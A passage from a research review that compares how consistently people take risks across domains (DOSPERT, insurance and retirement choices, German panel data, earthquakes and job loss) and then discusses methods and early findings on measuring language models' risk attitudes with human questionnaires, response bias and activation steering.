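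A fairer comparison would be with a model that lets each pair of domains correlate freely, without a general factor. The second-order model is a restricted version of this one, which would therefore fit at least as well. Reeck and colleagues thus show that the domains overlap, but not that one underlying trait explains the overlap better than separate links would, for example one between gambling and investing and another between health and ethics.

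#### What the remaining misfit means

Even with the general factor, the original model did not meet the usual standard for fit. Some items evidently share something that neither general boldness nor their assigned domain captures, which is unsurprising when one domain can include both drinking and seat belts. Reeck and colleagues used a statistical test to find where the model fit poorly, then freed nine more parameters, letting some items depend on a domain other than their own. This raised the CFI to 0.92.

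Reeck and colleagues argue that their changes avoid overfitting because they kept the domains and the general factor. This holds for the broad conclusion, since the general factor improved the fit just as clearly before the changes as after. The final model's good fit is less secure, because they chose the changes using the same 304 people's answers that they then fitted. Another sample might call for different changes.

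In the final model, the six domains' loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.20 to 0.86. The correlation between two domains in such a model is the product of their loadings, so the domains with the highest and lowest loadings would correlate at only about 0.18, even with measurement error removed. An average correlation for DOSPERT therefore hides large differences between pairs of domains.

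Satisfactory fit also can't establish that a general factor is a real cause. In a dissertation on bifactor models, Petras used simulations to show that different variants can fit the same data equally well, so some basic conclusions depend on which variant the researcher chooses. *Riskier Tests of the Validity of the Bifactor Model of Psychopathology* found that bifactor models of parents' ratings of 2,498 young people tended to produce unstable general or specific factors. The six-month retest suggests that R is more stable. But the mechanism behind a general factor can remain unclear even when the factor is well established. Psychologists still disagree about what produces g after more than a century of intelligence testing.

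#### Predicting paid gambles

Reeck and colleagues also had participants make 120 choices between a sure payment of $3 to $7 and a gamble, and paid out one at random. They then calculated how much extra expected value each person needed before accepting a gamble. People with higher general risk-taking needed less (a standardised coefficient of −0.17). The DOSPERT investing factor also had a negative association, but it fell just short of statistical significance (−0.12). The model fit significantly worse without the general factor's link to the gambles, but not without the investing factor's link.

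The researchers conclude that general risk attitudes predict financial risk-taking better than financial risk attitudes do, but the two coefficients are close and both are small. A coefficient of −0.17 corresponds to about 3% of the differences between people, which is consistent with the weak link between questionnaires and tasks in Frey and colleagues' much larger sample.

Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2011) had come to the opposite view in *Individual Risk Attitudes*, using the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. The survey asks people how willing they are to take risks in general, and then in driving, financial matters, leisure, career, health and dealings with other people. Answers to the general question correlated with both a lottery decision and whether the household owned shares. But according to Reeck and colleagues, the question about a particular domain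 predicted behaviour in that domain better than the general question did.

Reeck and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in method. The German survey measured each attitude with a single question and relied on people's reports of their own behavior, including in areas such as careers and health. Reeck and colleagues' study extracted both attitudes from one questionnaire and looked only at small paid gambles. Highhouse and colleagues' results suggest a simpler way to reconcile the two studies. A narrow measure works better for a narrow outcome in its own domain, while a general measure works better for an outcome that is broad or belongs to no particular domain. Small gambles may be too unlike investing to count as part of that domain, in which case the general measure would suit them better.

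### Insurance and retirement choices

Economists can reasonably object that what people say about risk may not match what they do, and that laboratory stakes are small. Insurance records avoid both problems because they show choices people made with their own money, often several in different contexts. Researchers can use each choice to infer a range for how risk-averse the person is.

An invented household can lower its deductible (the part of each claim that it pays itself) from $500 to $250 on both its house and its car, for an extra $30 a year on each. The yearly chance of a claim is 5% for the house and 10% for the car, and there is never more than one claim. The lower deductible saves an average of $12.50 a year on the house and $25 on the car, so the household loses money on average in both cases, but much more on the house. Under the CARA curve introduced earlier, it should take the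 lower deductible on the house only if its coefficient *a* is above about 0.0025 per dollar, while for the car *a* only needs to be above about 0.0005.

If the household takes the lower deductible on the house but refuses it on the car, its risk-aversion coefficient would have to be both above 0.0025 and below 0.0005. No single CARA curve fits both choices, so the household is acting as if it were more cautious about its house than about its car. It might also overestimate the chance of a burglary, and the choices alone can't distinguish these explanations.

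Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts*, used households' actual choices of home and car insurance deductibles to test whether each household had one stable risk preference. Their model assumed that households knew their true claim rates and maximised expected utility. They rejected the hypothesis of stable preferences, and did so again under several alternative assumptions. Many households looked more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars.

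This is evidence about how cautious households are overall, rather than how they rank against each other, since every household could be more cautious about its home by the same margin. *Novel assessment of risk tolerance in acute healthcare settings* also reports a difference in overall caution. Patients and staff chose between guaranteed and uncertain options in several sets of lotteries, and tended to be more risk-averse when the prize was health than when it was money.

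#### Six choices by 12,752 employees

Einav and colleagues instead compared how employees ranked in risk-taking across domains. They used data on 12,752 employees of Alcoa, an American aluminium company that introduced new benefits in 2004. The employees made five insurance choices (health, prescription drugs, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability) and one investment choice, the share of their retirement contributions to put into the safest funds. Within each domain, the options differed almost entirely in how much financial risk they left with the employee. For instance, the health plans' deductibles ranged from zero to $3,000, and just over half of the employees chose the plan with no deductible.

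The table gives the rank correlations between the choices.

| | Health | Drugs | Dental | Short-term disability | Long-term disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 0.40 | | | | |
| Dental | 0.24 | 0.28 | | | |
| Short-term disability | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 | | |
| Long-term disability | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.59 | |
| Retirement investing | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The fifteen correlations average 0.19. The ten between two kinds of insurance average 0.27 and are highest for the most similar pairs, while the five that involve retirement investing average 0.04. A method that treats each choice as a rough sign of an underlying continuous preference raises the overall average to 0.26.

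People in poor health may buy more of every kind of insurance without being especially cautious, so Einav and colleagues also adjusted for each employee's predicted and actual claims. The average correlation fell only from 0.26 to 0.23. Inertia doesn't seem to explain the agreement either, since the average rose slightly, to 0.28, when they dropped employees whose insurance choices all matched the defaults.

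Einav and colleagues explain why these correlations would fall short of 1 even if each person had one unchanging attitude to risk. Suppose each of 100 people has the same attitude in two domains, but some people are bolder than others. In one domain the risky option is so badly priced that only the boldest person takes it, and in the other it is so attractive that only the most cautious person refuses it. The correlation between their choices in the two domains is about 0.01, even though no one's attitude changes.

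The researchers also compared the correlation of 0.19 across domains with how consistently employees chose health plans from year to year. Alcoa changed its set of plans between 2003 and 2004, and an employee's choices in those two years correlated at just 0.20, which makes 0.19 across domains respectable. Between 2004 and 2005, when the plans did not change, the correlation was 0.85 to 0.90, presumably because most people let their old choice stand. An employee's other choices also predicted each insurance choice far better than age, sex, pay and other personal details did. In health insurance, the other choices accounted for 23% of the variance and the personal details for 4%. Retirement investing was the exception, where the other choices accounted for 0.4% and the personal details for 4%.

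Einav and colleagues then extended the comparison in the deductible example from two domains to all six, and measured how many employees' choices fit a single degree of risk aversion. They adjusted each domain separately, but identically for every employee, to absorb any general tendency to over- or underestimate its risks. With these adjustments, about 30% of employees made choices that fit across all six domains, including about 5% who would have fit under any adjustments because they always picked the safest option. Without the adjustments, the share fell below 10%, but adjusting retirement investing alone brought it back to 28%. So for most of the employees whose choices could fit, the main obstacle was that people treated investments quite differently from insurance.

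All six decisions concern money, even the one about health insurance. An employee who declines dental cover is taking a financial risk rather than a health risk. The study therefore compares risk-taking across financial contexts. Its low figures for retirement investing are a reason not to treat "finance" as one domain, as DOSPERT's designers had already found with gambling and investing.

*Different Contexts* (Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu, 2018) may explain part of the conflict between the earlier insurance results. It compared how households ranked by risk attitude in five contexts: deductibles on three kinds of property insurance and coverage limits on two kinds of liability insurance. The ranking was stable between contexts with stakes of the same magnitude, but not between contexts with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to account for this.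 If stakes matter this much within insurance, some apparent differences between domains elsewhere may reflect differences in stakes, as when a small bet is compared with spinal surgery.

### How both readings can be right

For a long time, many decision researchers thought consistency in risk-taking was largely a myth. They could cite the bungee jumpers who were careful with money, and Blais and Weber's sevenfold variance ratio. More recent work has moved towards a general trait, and its best evidence is the general factor R. The two positions conflict much less than they seem to.

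A correlation of 0.3 leaves room for many exceptions, such as the bungee jumpers. Among investors one standard deviation bolder than average, about 38% would still be below average for health risks. The same correlation is compatible with a reliable general trait, which emerges when researchers average over many people and many domains. Frey and colleagues conclude that risk preference, like intelligence, has both general and domain-specific parts.

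People's risk attitudes are partly general and partly specific to each domain. Correlations between domains come close to zero only when they involve retirement investing or behavioural tasks. But Frey and colleagues needed seven specific factors as well as a general one, and drug insurance choices predict health insurance choices better than they predict disability insurance choices. The standard economic assumption of one utility curve over wealth fits the evidence even less well than a purely general attitude would, because people's level of caution also differs between domains. The insurance studies rely on assumptions about what people believe, however, and Dillenberger and Lu (2026), in *Pure Risk*, add that such studies don't separate people's attitude to risk from the utility they attach to the outcomes.

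It is still unclear whether the general trait, R, is a single disposition that makes people more willing to take risks in every domain or a summary of many smaller overlaps. For example, impulsivity might link drinking to gambling, and low income might link caution about investments to caution about job changes. Both explanations predict much the same correlations across domains.

### Correlations for comparison with a model

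The right human figure for comparison depends on how a study measured the model. If researchers compare a model's answers on two parts of DOSPERT, the closest match is the average human correlation between DOSPERT domains, which is one-third. But Wang and colleagues trained models on lotteries and then gave them the questionnaire, which meant crossing from a behavioural task to self-report. The human correlation between those two kinds of measure is only about 0.06. A model whose risk attitude transfers from lotteries to a questionnaire therefore shows a link that is very weak in people, even within finance.

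The table lists the usable averages. Its last column shows roughly what each correlation would be if the measures contained no random error. For Frey and colleagues' data, this estimate is one average divided by another. Those corrections are uncertain because methodologists advise against correcting measures whose reliability is below 0.7. The questionnaire row also includes pairs from the same domain and impulsivity scales. A correction would make no sense for the insurance choices because the only available reliability estimates range from 0.20, when the plans changed, to 0.90, when they didn't.

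| Comparison | Source | Average correlation | Reliability | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two DOSPERT domains | Blais and Weber, recalculated | about 0.33 | 0.66 to 0.84 (alpha) | just over 0.4 |
| Two questionnaire measures | Frey and colleagues (2017) | 0.20 | 0.68 (six-month retest) | 0.29 |
| Questionnaire and reported risky activities | Frey and colleagues (2017) | 0.13 | 0.68 and 0.65 (retest) | 0.20 |
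| Questionnaire and behavioural task | Frey and colleagues (2017) | 0.06 | 0.68 and 0.46 (retest) | 0.11 |
| Two behavioural tasks | Frey and colleagues (2017) | 0.08 | 0.46 (retest) | 0.17 |
| Two kinds of insurance | Einav and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.20 to 0.90 (health plan, year to year) | none |
| Insurance and retirement investing | Einav and colleagues | 0.04 | as above for insurance | none |

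## Whether a change in one domain spreads to others in people

Fine-tuning changes a model's attitude, whereas the correlations above describe existing differences between people. Studies that follow the same people over time are a closer comparison to fine-tuning. Long-running surveys can show whether people who become bolder in one domain also become bolder in others. Other studies follow people through a shock, such as an earthquake or the loss of a job, but most of these measure only one domain, so they can't show whether a change spreads.

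### Ten years of answers from Germany

Josef, Richter and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and Change in Risk-Taking Propensity Across the Adult Life Span*, used the German Socio-Economic Panel, the household survey that Dohmen and colleagues had also used. In 2004, 2009 and 2014, participants rated their willingness to take risks in six domains from 0 to 10. The analysis covers 11,903 people who answered at least twice. In the researchers' model, each person has a starting level and a slope in each domain, where the slope is the person's change over ten years.

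The fifteen correlations between the slopes ranged from 0.42 to 0.72 and averaged 0.58, so people who became bolder relative to their peers in one domain usually did so in the others. The table shows the results for finance. Its third column converts each correlation into points on the rating scale, using the spread of people's changes in each domain. The standard deviation of the changes was about 0.86 points for health and 0.88 for finance, so an extra point of change in finance goes with about 0.55 extra points in health (0.56 × 0.86 / 0.88). These conversions are rough because the spreads are uncertain.

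| Domain | Correlation with change in finance | Expected change per extra point in finance | Average ten-year change, men in their early forties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0.65 | 0.91 | +0.21 |
| Recreation | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.16 |
| Work | 0.59 | 0.78 | −0.48 |
| Health | 0.56 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Social | 0.49 | 0.45 | +0.03 |

The averages in the last column differ in size and even in direction, and the matching figure for finance is −0.28. These differences don't conflict with the correlations, which concern who changed more than others, but they do suggest that something specific to each domain also contributes to the changes. Josef and colleagues speculate that people report riskier driving over the years because they feel increasingly competent at the wheel. That would be a change in perceived danger, like Tom's confidence on the ski run, rather than in attitude to risk.

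The average of 0.58 isn't comparable with the one-third for DOSPERT, because the slopes leave out much of the random error in individual answers and because answers to the German questions are more closely correlated to begin with. Their reported alpha of 0.85, which covers the six domains and a seventh question about risk in general, implies an average correlation of about 0.45 before correcting for error. Changes in people's risk attitudes therefore seem to be about as closely linked across domains as the attitudes themselves.

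Risk-taking in different domains can also change together because of a shared cause, such as ageing. *Life-Course Trajectories of Risk-Taking Propensity* (2023), which combined 26 long-term samples totalling 187,733 people, found that risk-taking falls with age both in general and in specific domains. A summary from the Berlin School of Economics describes a less uniform pattern in the German data, with declines in finance, work and leisure but little change in health. But Josef and colleagues adjusted for age, so the typical effect of ageing can't explain their correlations. Income doesn't explain them well either, since changes in income were almost unrelated to changes in risk-taking. Changes in personality were somewhat more strongly correlated with changes in risk-taking, but no correlation was above 0.28.

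Mental health is a more promising candidate for a common cause. Using the same survey, Li, Richter and Steinorth (2021) found in *Mental health changes and the willingness to take risks* that people become less willing to take risks when their mental health worsens and more willing when it improves. Someone recovering from depression might become more willing to invest, change jobs and go skiing, without a change in one causing a change in another. People also answer all the domain questions in one sitting, so a good mood on the day they answered in 2014 could look like a ten-year rise in willingness to take risks in every domain.

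### Poor returns and lost jobs

A shock gives better evidence about causes when it hits some people and not others for reasons unrelated to their attitudes. Malmendier and Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 to test whether living through poor markets makes people financially cautious. According to NBER's *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking* (2009), a summary of an earlier version, they calculated an "experienced" return for each household as a weighted average of past returns. People who had lived through lower stock returns reported less willingness to take financial risks. They were also less likely to own stocks, and those who did invested a smaller fraction of their money in them.

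The same people were more pessimistic about future returns, so part of the effect probably comes from their beliefs about shares rather than from greater aversion to risk. People who had experienced low bond returns were also less likely to own bonds. This suggests that they learned something specific to bonds, because general caution would, if anything, favour bonds, which are usually the safer investment.

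In *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, Cordes and Dierkes (2017) found that economic growth over a person's lifetime predicted share ownership among Germans raised in the West, but not among those raised under communism in the East. Both studies covered only finance, so they cannot show whether bad markets make people more careful with their health.

Hetschko and Preuss (2015), in *Income in Jeopardy*, used the German survey to study job loss. They included only job losses caused by the closure of a whole workplace, because individual dismissals can result from a worker's own risk-taking. They compared 239 such cases with 37,461 observations of workers who kept their jobs. Job loss lowered people's general willingness to take risks by 0.33 points on the 0-to-10 scale, or about 0.15 standard deviations. The drop began before the closure and was larger among better-paid workers.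 It had disappeared by the second interview after the closure.

This study also used only the question about risk in general. Repeating the analysis with the separate domain questions would be difficult with so few closures. The standard error of the main estimate was 0.145 points, so an effect half as large on willingness to take health risks would be hard to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

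The workers' underlying preferences may not have changed. Hetschko and Preuss assume that people become more cautious about a given gamble as they become poorer, unlike an agent with the CARA curve. On that assumption, someone who expects to earn less, or who faces a large uninsured risk, will avoid other risks even though their utility curve is the same. In the later version of the paper, Hetschko and Preuss (2020) conclude that lower and less certain income expectations may explain the effect. Training a model on lotteries does not give it a lower or less certain income, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect transfer in the model.

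### The pandemic

A threat to people's health may also make them less willing to take financial risks. *Financial Risk-Taking under Health Risk* (2023) tested this with more than 5,000 Germans over five survey waves during the COVID-19 pandemic. When infections rose locally, people reported more fear and invested less in a risky asset. The effect on investment stopped once vaccines became available.

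Here a change in health circumstances did affect financial choices, and the comparison across places and times is fairly convincing evidence that the link was causal. But the infections changed the danger people faced, not necessarily their attitude to a given danger. The effect also ended when vaccines arrived, which suggests that people were responding to their circumstances rather than developing a new disposition. A study that made people more cautious about health without changing the actual risks would be a closer parallel to fine-tuning.

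Sevi and Shook (2021), in *Health and Financial Risk-Taking Propensity During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed 488 American adults in March, April and May 2020 about their willingness to take health and financial risks. Both fell between March and April, then levelled off. Since the pandemic threatened people's incomes as well as their health, each fall could be a direct response to the threat in that domain. Everyone in the sample was also living through the pandemic, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

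### Earthquakes

*Do Risk Preferences Change?* (Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe, 2015) compares people in parts of Japan where the ground shook more and less in the March 2011 earthquake. It uses a survey that asked about a lottery one or two months before the earthquake and again ten or eleven months after it. The lottery offered an even chance of 100,000 yen (about $1,000) or nothing, and people said whether they would buy a ticket at each of eight prices. The question stated the odds and the prize, so a change in the price someone would pay is much easier to attribute to their attitude to risk than a change in their shareholding is.

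Men in places hit harder by the earthquake became more willing to gamble. Above a threshold of strong shaking, a tenfold increase in ground acceleration lowered their measured risk aversion by 5.3% of its earlier average, about half the gap between men and women before the earthquake. The results for women were weaker and sometimes in the opposite direction. In the later version, Hanaoka and colleagues (2018) found that the effect on men was almost as large after five years.

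The researchers also checked three kinds of behaviour:

- Gambling at least once a week, which 14.5% of men did before the earthquake, became more common among men as the shaking increased.
- Drinking five or more cans of beer, or the equivalent, almost every day also became more common, but the result was only marginally significant.
- Smoking more than 30 cigarettes a day showed no similar pattern.

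The extra gambling fits the lottery answers, but both involve money. Drinking and smoking affect health, and the results for them are mixed. Only 2.4% of men, about 36 of the 1,514 in the sample, were in each of the extreme drinking and smoking groups before the earthquake, so the study could easily have missed a real effect on smoking. Average drinking, smoking and gambling did not change significantly.

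Even a clear rise in heavy drinking would not show that boldness about money had spread to health. Men in the harder-hit places also reported more stress, depression and trouble sleeping, and some may have drunk to cope. The earthquake affected their emotions, homes and surroundings at once, so it did not change one domain alone. These men became bolder as their mental health worsened, which is odd because Li and colleagues found the opposite in Germany.

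Disasters don't have a consistent effect either. Hanaoka and colleagues list studies that found more risk aversion after disasters in Indonesia and Thailand, and less after Hurricane Katrina. Some of the disagreement may come from surveying people only afterwards. When Hanaoka and colleagues used only their own post-earthquake data, the effect on men disappeared, apparently because cautious people already tended to live in places with lower earthquake risk. *Revealing risk preferences* (2024) found that Turkey's 2023 earthquake changed risk preferences mainly among women, but it used a single index, so it can't show whether the change spread across domains.

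### Experiments and the size of a causal baseline

A randomised experiment that made half the participants bolder with money could avoid many of these problems, provided the researchers also asked everyone how dangerous the health choices seemed.

Hanaoka and colleagues cite laboratory experiments on what changes people's risk-taking, but these do not test whether a change in one domain spreads to others. Cohn and colleagues (2015) found that negative shocks made financial professionals more risk-averse in an experiment on financial risk-taking. Other experiments use films or stories to induce fear, sadness or anger before people make risky decisions. They test whether an emotion affects a decision, not whether a new attitude to money carries over to health.

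A test of spread would need many participants. If an experiment raised financial risk-taking by 0.2 standard deviations and half of that carried over to health risk-taking, the study would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.1 standard deviation shift in health risk-taking at the 5% significance level.

None of the studies described here changed people's attitude to risk in one domain alone and measured the effect in another, so they don't provide a firm causal baseline. The most useful figure is the German one, in which attitude to health risks changed by about half a point for each extra point of change in attitude to financial risks. This is probably closer to a ceiling than an estimate of the causal effect, because it also includes anything that changes both attitudes at once and any influence of health attitudes on financial ones. That holds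 only if the shared influences mostly push both attitudes in the same direction, as better mental health seems to do. The causal effect of finance on health could be anywhere from zero to about half a point, and this evidence can't narrow the range further.

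## Giving a human risk questionnaire to a language model

The most direct way to compare a model with these human figures is to give it DOSPERT, so that its scores are in the same units as the human norms. But the scores may not mean the same thing. A model can rate its likelihood of bungee jumping even though it has no body, and its ratings may poorly predict the risks it takes when it makes decisions.

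### Prompts and answers

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, gave DOSPERT to four models one item at a time, repeating the instructions and the response scale in every prompt. People see all the items on one form. A model can also answer the whole questionnaire in a single conversation, but it can then see its earlier answers and may match later ones to them, which would make the domains look more alike than they are. Separate prompts avoid this. Researchers who prefer one conversation can at least shuffle the items between runs to see whether the order matters.

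They also have to choose between sampling answers and reading probabilities. Sampling means letting the model reply, usually many times, and averaging the ratings. Reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible ratings takes only a single pass. Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's probabilities for one item like this:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
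| Before | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 2.50 |
| After | 10% | 35% | 25% | 10% | 20% | 0% | 2.95 |

The most likely answer is 2 both times, so a researcher who recorded only that answer would see no change. The researcher could detect the rise in the average by sampling, but only with many runs. With five runs before and five after, the difference in averages would have a standard error of about 0.8.

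Kocielnik and colleagues read the probabilities and scored each item by the logarithm of the odds of a 5, 6 or 7 against a 1, 2 or 3. In the example, this score goes from −2.1 to −1.3. It has no upper limit, so a strong effect can't run into the end of the scale. But the human norms are average ratings, so a comparison with people needs average ratings from the model too. Reading probabilities can also mislead if the model wouldn't have started its reply with a number. On DOSPERT, almost all the probability fell on valid ratings, but a model that normally reasons before it answers might still choose a different rating after reasoning.

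A prompt can address the model as itself or assign it a role. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, told models to act like survey participants. Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, also had models answer as members of various social groups to study the models' stereotypes. They point out that such answers may reflect a model's assumptions about a group rather than the group itself. Similarly, a model playing a survey participant may give the answers it associates with a typical participant. A developer who wants to know how training changed an assistant should therefore test it without assigning it a role, before and after training.

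A model may reply that it is an AI and doesn't ski, or it may refuse outright. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered DOSPERT but refused a 106-item scale of ethical violations that Zeng and colleagues wrote. Dropping the refused items can distort a comparison. Suppose a model refuses the two health items on heavy drinking and unprotected sex and rates the other four at 2. If after training it still rates those four at 2 but now rates the other two at 3, its health average rises from 2 to 2.33, although none of the original four ratings changed. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) treats non-answers as a separate measurement. It also advises reporting uncertainty separately for each language, because translating a questionnaire can change a model's scores.

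### What the items measure in something without a body

DOSPERT's six recreational items and six health items all require a body, and its six financial items require an income. When a model gives bungee jumping a 5, it could be predicting what a typical person would say, playing a bold character, or expressing approval of bungee jumping, and the rating alone doesn't show which. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) raise the same problem about human questionnaires in general, and suggest that stable profiles might emerge only from instruments designed for models.

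For many purposes, it makes more sense to ask the model for advice, since giving advice is something models actually do. A researcher could describe a healthy 30-year-old who is nervous about a bungee jump with a licensed operator, and ask whether the model would recommend it. The prompt can also state the danger and the likely benefit, so a change in the advice is less likely to come from a change in perceived risk. This would suit the developer in the opening case, who needs to know what the model tells users about surgery.

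The drawback of advice questions is that the DOSPERT norms no longer apply. The norms describe how people rate their own behavior, and people may be more cautious or bolder when advising others, so the researcher would have to ask people the same advice questions. The original items are still useful for a rough comparison with existing human data. A few also make more literal sense because they describe activities a model could carry out in some form, such as passing off somebody else's work as its own.

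Models have probably seen DOSPERT in training, since its items and average scores have been in print for two decades. A model might reproduce typical human answers from memory. Zhou and colleagues checked for contamination by changing names and numbers in three reasoning tests, and most models scored about the same. But DOSPERT was not among those tests, and its questions, unlike theirs, have no correct answers. A comparable check for DOSPERT would replace its activities with less familiar ones of similar danger, such as a difficult cave dive instead of the ski run. Memorised answers matter less when a study compares a model with an earlier version of itself, although they could make the questionnaire less sensitive to a real change.

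### Early results

Zeng and colleagues gave 12 models a 50-item version of DOSPERT with a five-point scale. Each model's total was fairly stable over five runs. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed between 38% and 40% of the maximum, and LLaMA 3.2-3b's between 58% and 64%. Risk-taking scores were highest for recreational and social items and lowest for ethical ones, where five of the 12 models gave every item the lowest possible rating.

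On a scale from the lowest possible score (0%) to the highest (100%), the models averaged 3% for ethical risks and 16% for health risks, while the adults in Blais and Weber's 2006 study averaged 30% and 41%. The models scored higher than people for recreational risks, at 62% against 46%. The two studies used different items and rating scales, so only the large gaps mean much. If a model already has the lowest possible ethical score, the questionnaire can't show whether making it more cautious about money also makes it more cautious about ethical risks.

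Zhou and colleagues asked models how risky various activities seemed and how likely they would be to do them. The models rated moral and health risks far higher than people did. They also rated recreational activities as very risky, but they often said they were more willing than people to take risks. Their benchmark, which Zhou and colleagues designed, scores lower risk-taking and higher perceived risk as more rational. This is hard to defend, since turning down a good gamble can also be a mistake. Most of the models in both studies came out between 2022 and 2024, so the results may not describe current ones.

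### A preference for high or low numbers

A respondent may favour one end of a scale regardless of the item's content. Psychologists call this response bias, and they detect it with reverse-keyed items, on which a high rating means less of the trait. An anxious person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", but someone who favours high numbers agrees with both.

Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models on a personality inventory and on 24 instruments from the battery that Frey and colleagues used in 2017. On the personality inventory, people's average ratings for ordinary and reversed items were negatively correlated (−0.69 to −0.82), as they should be if the answers reflect a trait. The models' ratings were positively correlated (+0.61 to +0.81). Meyer and colleagues estimate that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with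 9–16% between people. The most capable models showed less bias, but still more than the average person.

DOSPERT has no reversed items, so its scores can't distinguish boldness from a preference for high numbers. A high Cronbach's alpha can't distinguish the two either. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally suggest a coherent trait. When half the items were reversed, agreement between items fell to about zero. This held whether or not the models could see earlier items, and whether researchers had them generate answers or read the probabilities they assigned to each answer.

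*Measuring Behavioural Signatures* is more favourable to questionnaires. It finds that repeated runs contain stable information about which model is answering, and concludes that the profiles are not arbitrary products of the prompt. This is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' finding that a model's bias is stable, because a stable bias would produce a recognisable profile.

Meyer and colleagues compared different models, whereas a transfer study compares one model before and after training. A constant bias would cancel out in the second comparison, but training could change the bias. Suppose training adds half a point to every rating. Each six-item domain score then rises by 3 points, which is 0.39 human standard deviations for finance and 0.41 for health. Risk-taking learned from financial training would seem to have transferred fully to health, even though the model's attitude to risk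 had not changed in either domain.

Adding reversed items, such as wearing a seat belt on every trip, would expose this. Meyer and colleagues model a rating as the sum of the trait, the bias and random error, with the trait's sign flipped for reversed items. If ratings rise by 0.8 for risky activities and by 0.4 for cautious ones, the trait has risen by half the difference, 0.2, and the bias by half the sum, 0.6. They also suggest an easier method, reversing the rating scale for half the items, but nobody has tested it yet.

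### Self-description and behaviour

Even without response bias, a questionnaire score may not predict what a model does. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models how they intended to act in particular tasks and then gave them the tasks. One was the Columbia Card Task, in which each card turned over either earns points or carries a large penalty and ends the round. Intentions correlated with behaviour in this task at 0.22 within one conversation and 0.12 across separate ones. The correlations were much higher for a test of honesty, at 0.67 and 0.53. Answers to broad personality questions predicted almost nothing in any task. Assigning personas made the models' self-descriptions more consistent between conversations but didn't make their behaviour match those descriptions.

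These mismatches might arise because human questionnaires use the wrong vocabulary for models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested this with 300 items about things models do, such as flattering users and refusing too often. The gap between self-report and behaviour remained for every trait except wordiness. People have a similar gap for risk, since their questionnaire scores are very weakly linked to their results on behavioural tasks.

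#### Steering the questionnaire and the task

A questionnaire and a task are different prompts, so they could put the model in different internal states. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues addressed this with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers, called a direction, to a model's internal activity as it processes text. This changes the output but not the model's weights. They could therefore add the same direction while a model filled in a questionnaire and while it made risky choices.

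The researchers used four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral families, each with about 7 or 8 billion weights. In the behavioural tests, the card task and the balloon task, the models stated in advance how many cards they would turn over or how many times they would pump. The questionnaires were DOSPERT and the Big Five Inventory, a personality test that never mentions risk, which the researchers scored for the personality profile typical of risk-takers.

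Most of the directions came from recording a model's internal activity in two contrasting conditions and subtracting one average from the other. The nine methods drew on four kinds of material:

- Task instructions told the model to take or avoid risks in a particular game.
- The model's own choices supplied a contrast between games where it chose to go far and games where it stopped early, with no text about risk attitudes.
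- Risk descriptions portrayed bold and cautious people without mentioning the games.
- Personality descriptions portrayed, for example, outgoing and careless people without mentioning risk.

Random directions also move a model's answers a little, so the researchers used them as a baseline. An effect counted only if it went the intended way and exceeded 3.5 standard deviations of the random effects. In the table, a cell is one method applied to one model on one test, and the medians are in the same standard deviations.

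| Source of direction | Effect on behaviour | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 cells, median 6.2 | 24 of 32 cells, median 6.9 (personality) and 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| Model's own choices | 16 of 16 cells, median 42.1 | median 1.8, within the random range |
| Risk and personality descriptions | 0 of 40 cells, medians 0.7 and 0.4 | 31 of 40 cells, medians 6.6 and 8.9 |

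Directions built from descriptions of people usually made the models describe themselves as greater risk-takers, but never made their choices reliably riskier. Directions built from a model's own choices strongly changed its behaviour only in the game they came from, and kept 7% of their effect in the other game. Both were simple games about when to stop, yet there was little sign of a general boldness that steering could increase.

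Task instructions seemed to affect both self-report and behaviour, but much of their effect on behaviour came from cues about which answer to give. For example, telling a model to turn over as many cards as possible also tells it to choose a large number. When the researchers took the directions built from these instructions and removed the components associated with quantities, wording and answer formats, only 32% of the behavioural effect remained. A direction built from an instruction to turn over many cards, with no mention of risk, moved card choices more than one built from an explicit command to take maximum risks.

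Kocielnik and colleagues also combined directions that moved behaviour with directions that moved self-report. Behaviour and self-report shifted together in 91% of cases. Reversing the self-report direction made them shift in opposite directions in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model. A model can therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

#### How far the result extends

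Weak descriptions do not seem to explain the lack of a general effect on behaviour. Steering at eight times the normal strength still produced only scattered shifts in particular models and games, some of them towards caution. The same descriptions had a much larger effect as ordinary prompts, but most of it was still on self-report, and behaviour made up a median of about 15% of the total.

The measurements have weaknesses. On the balloon task, the models put only about 4% of their probability on valid answers. On DOSPERT, the random-direction yardstick didn't track how responsive each model was, so the researchers consider the pooled DOSPERT effects the least reliable in the study. The finding that descriptions left behaviour almost unchanged doesn't depend on DOSPERT, so it is more reliable than the exact size of any DOSPERT effect. The models were also small, and each test involved a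 single decision rather than a long task.

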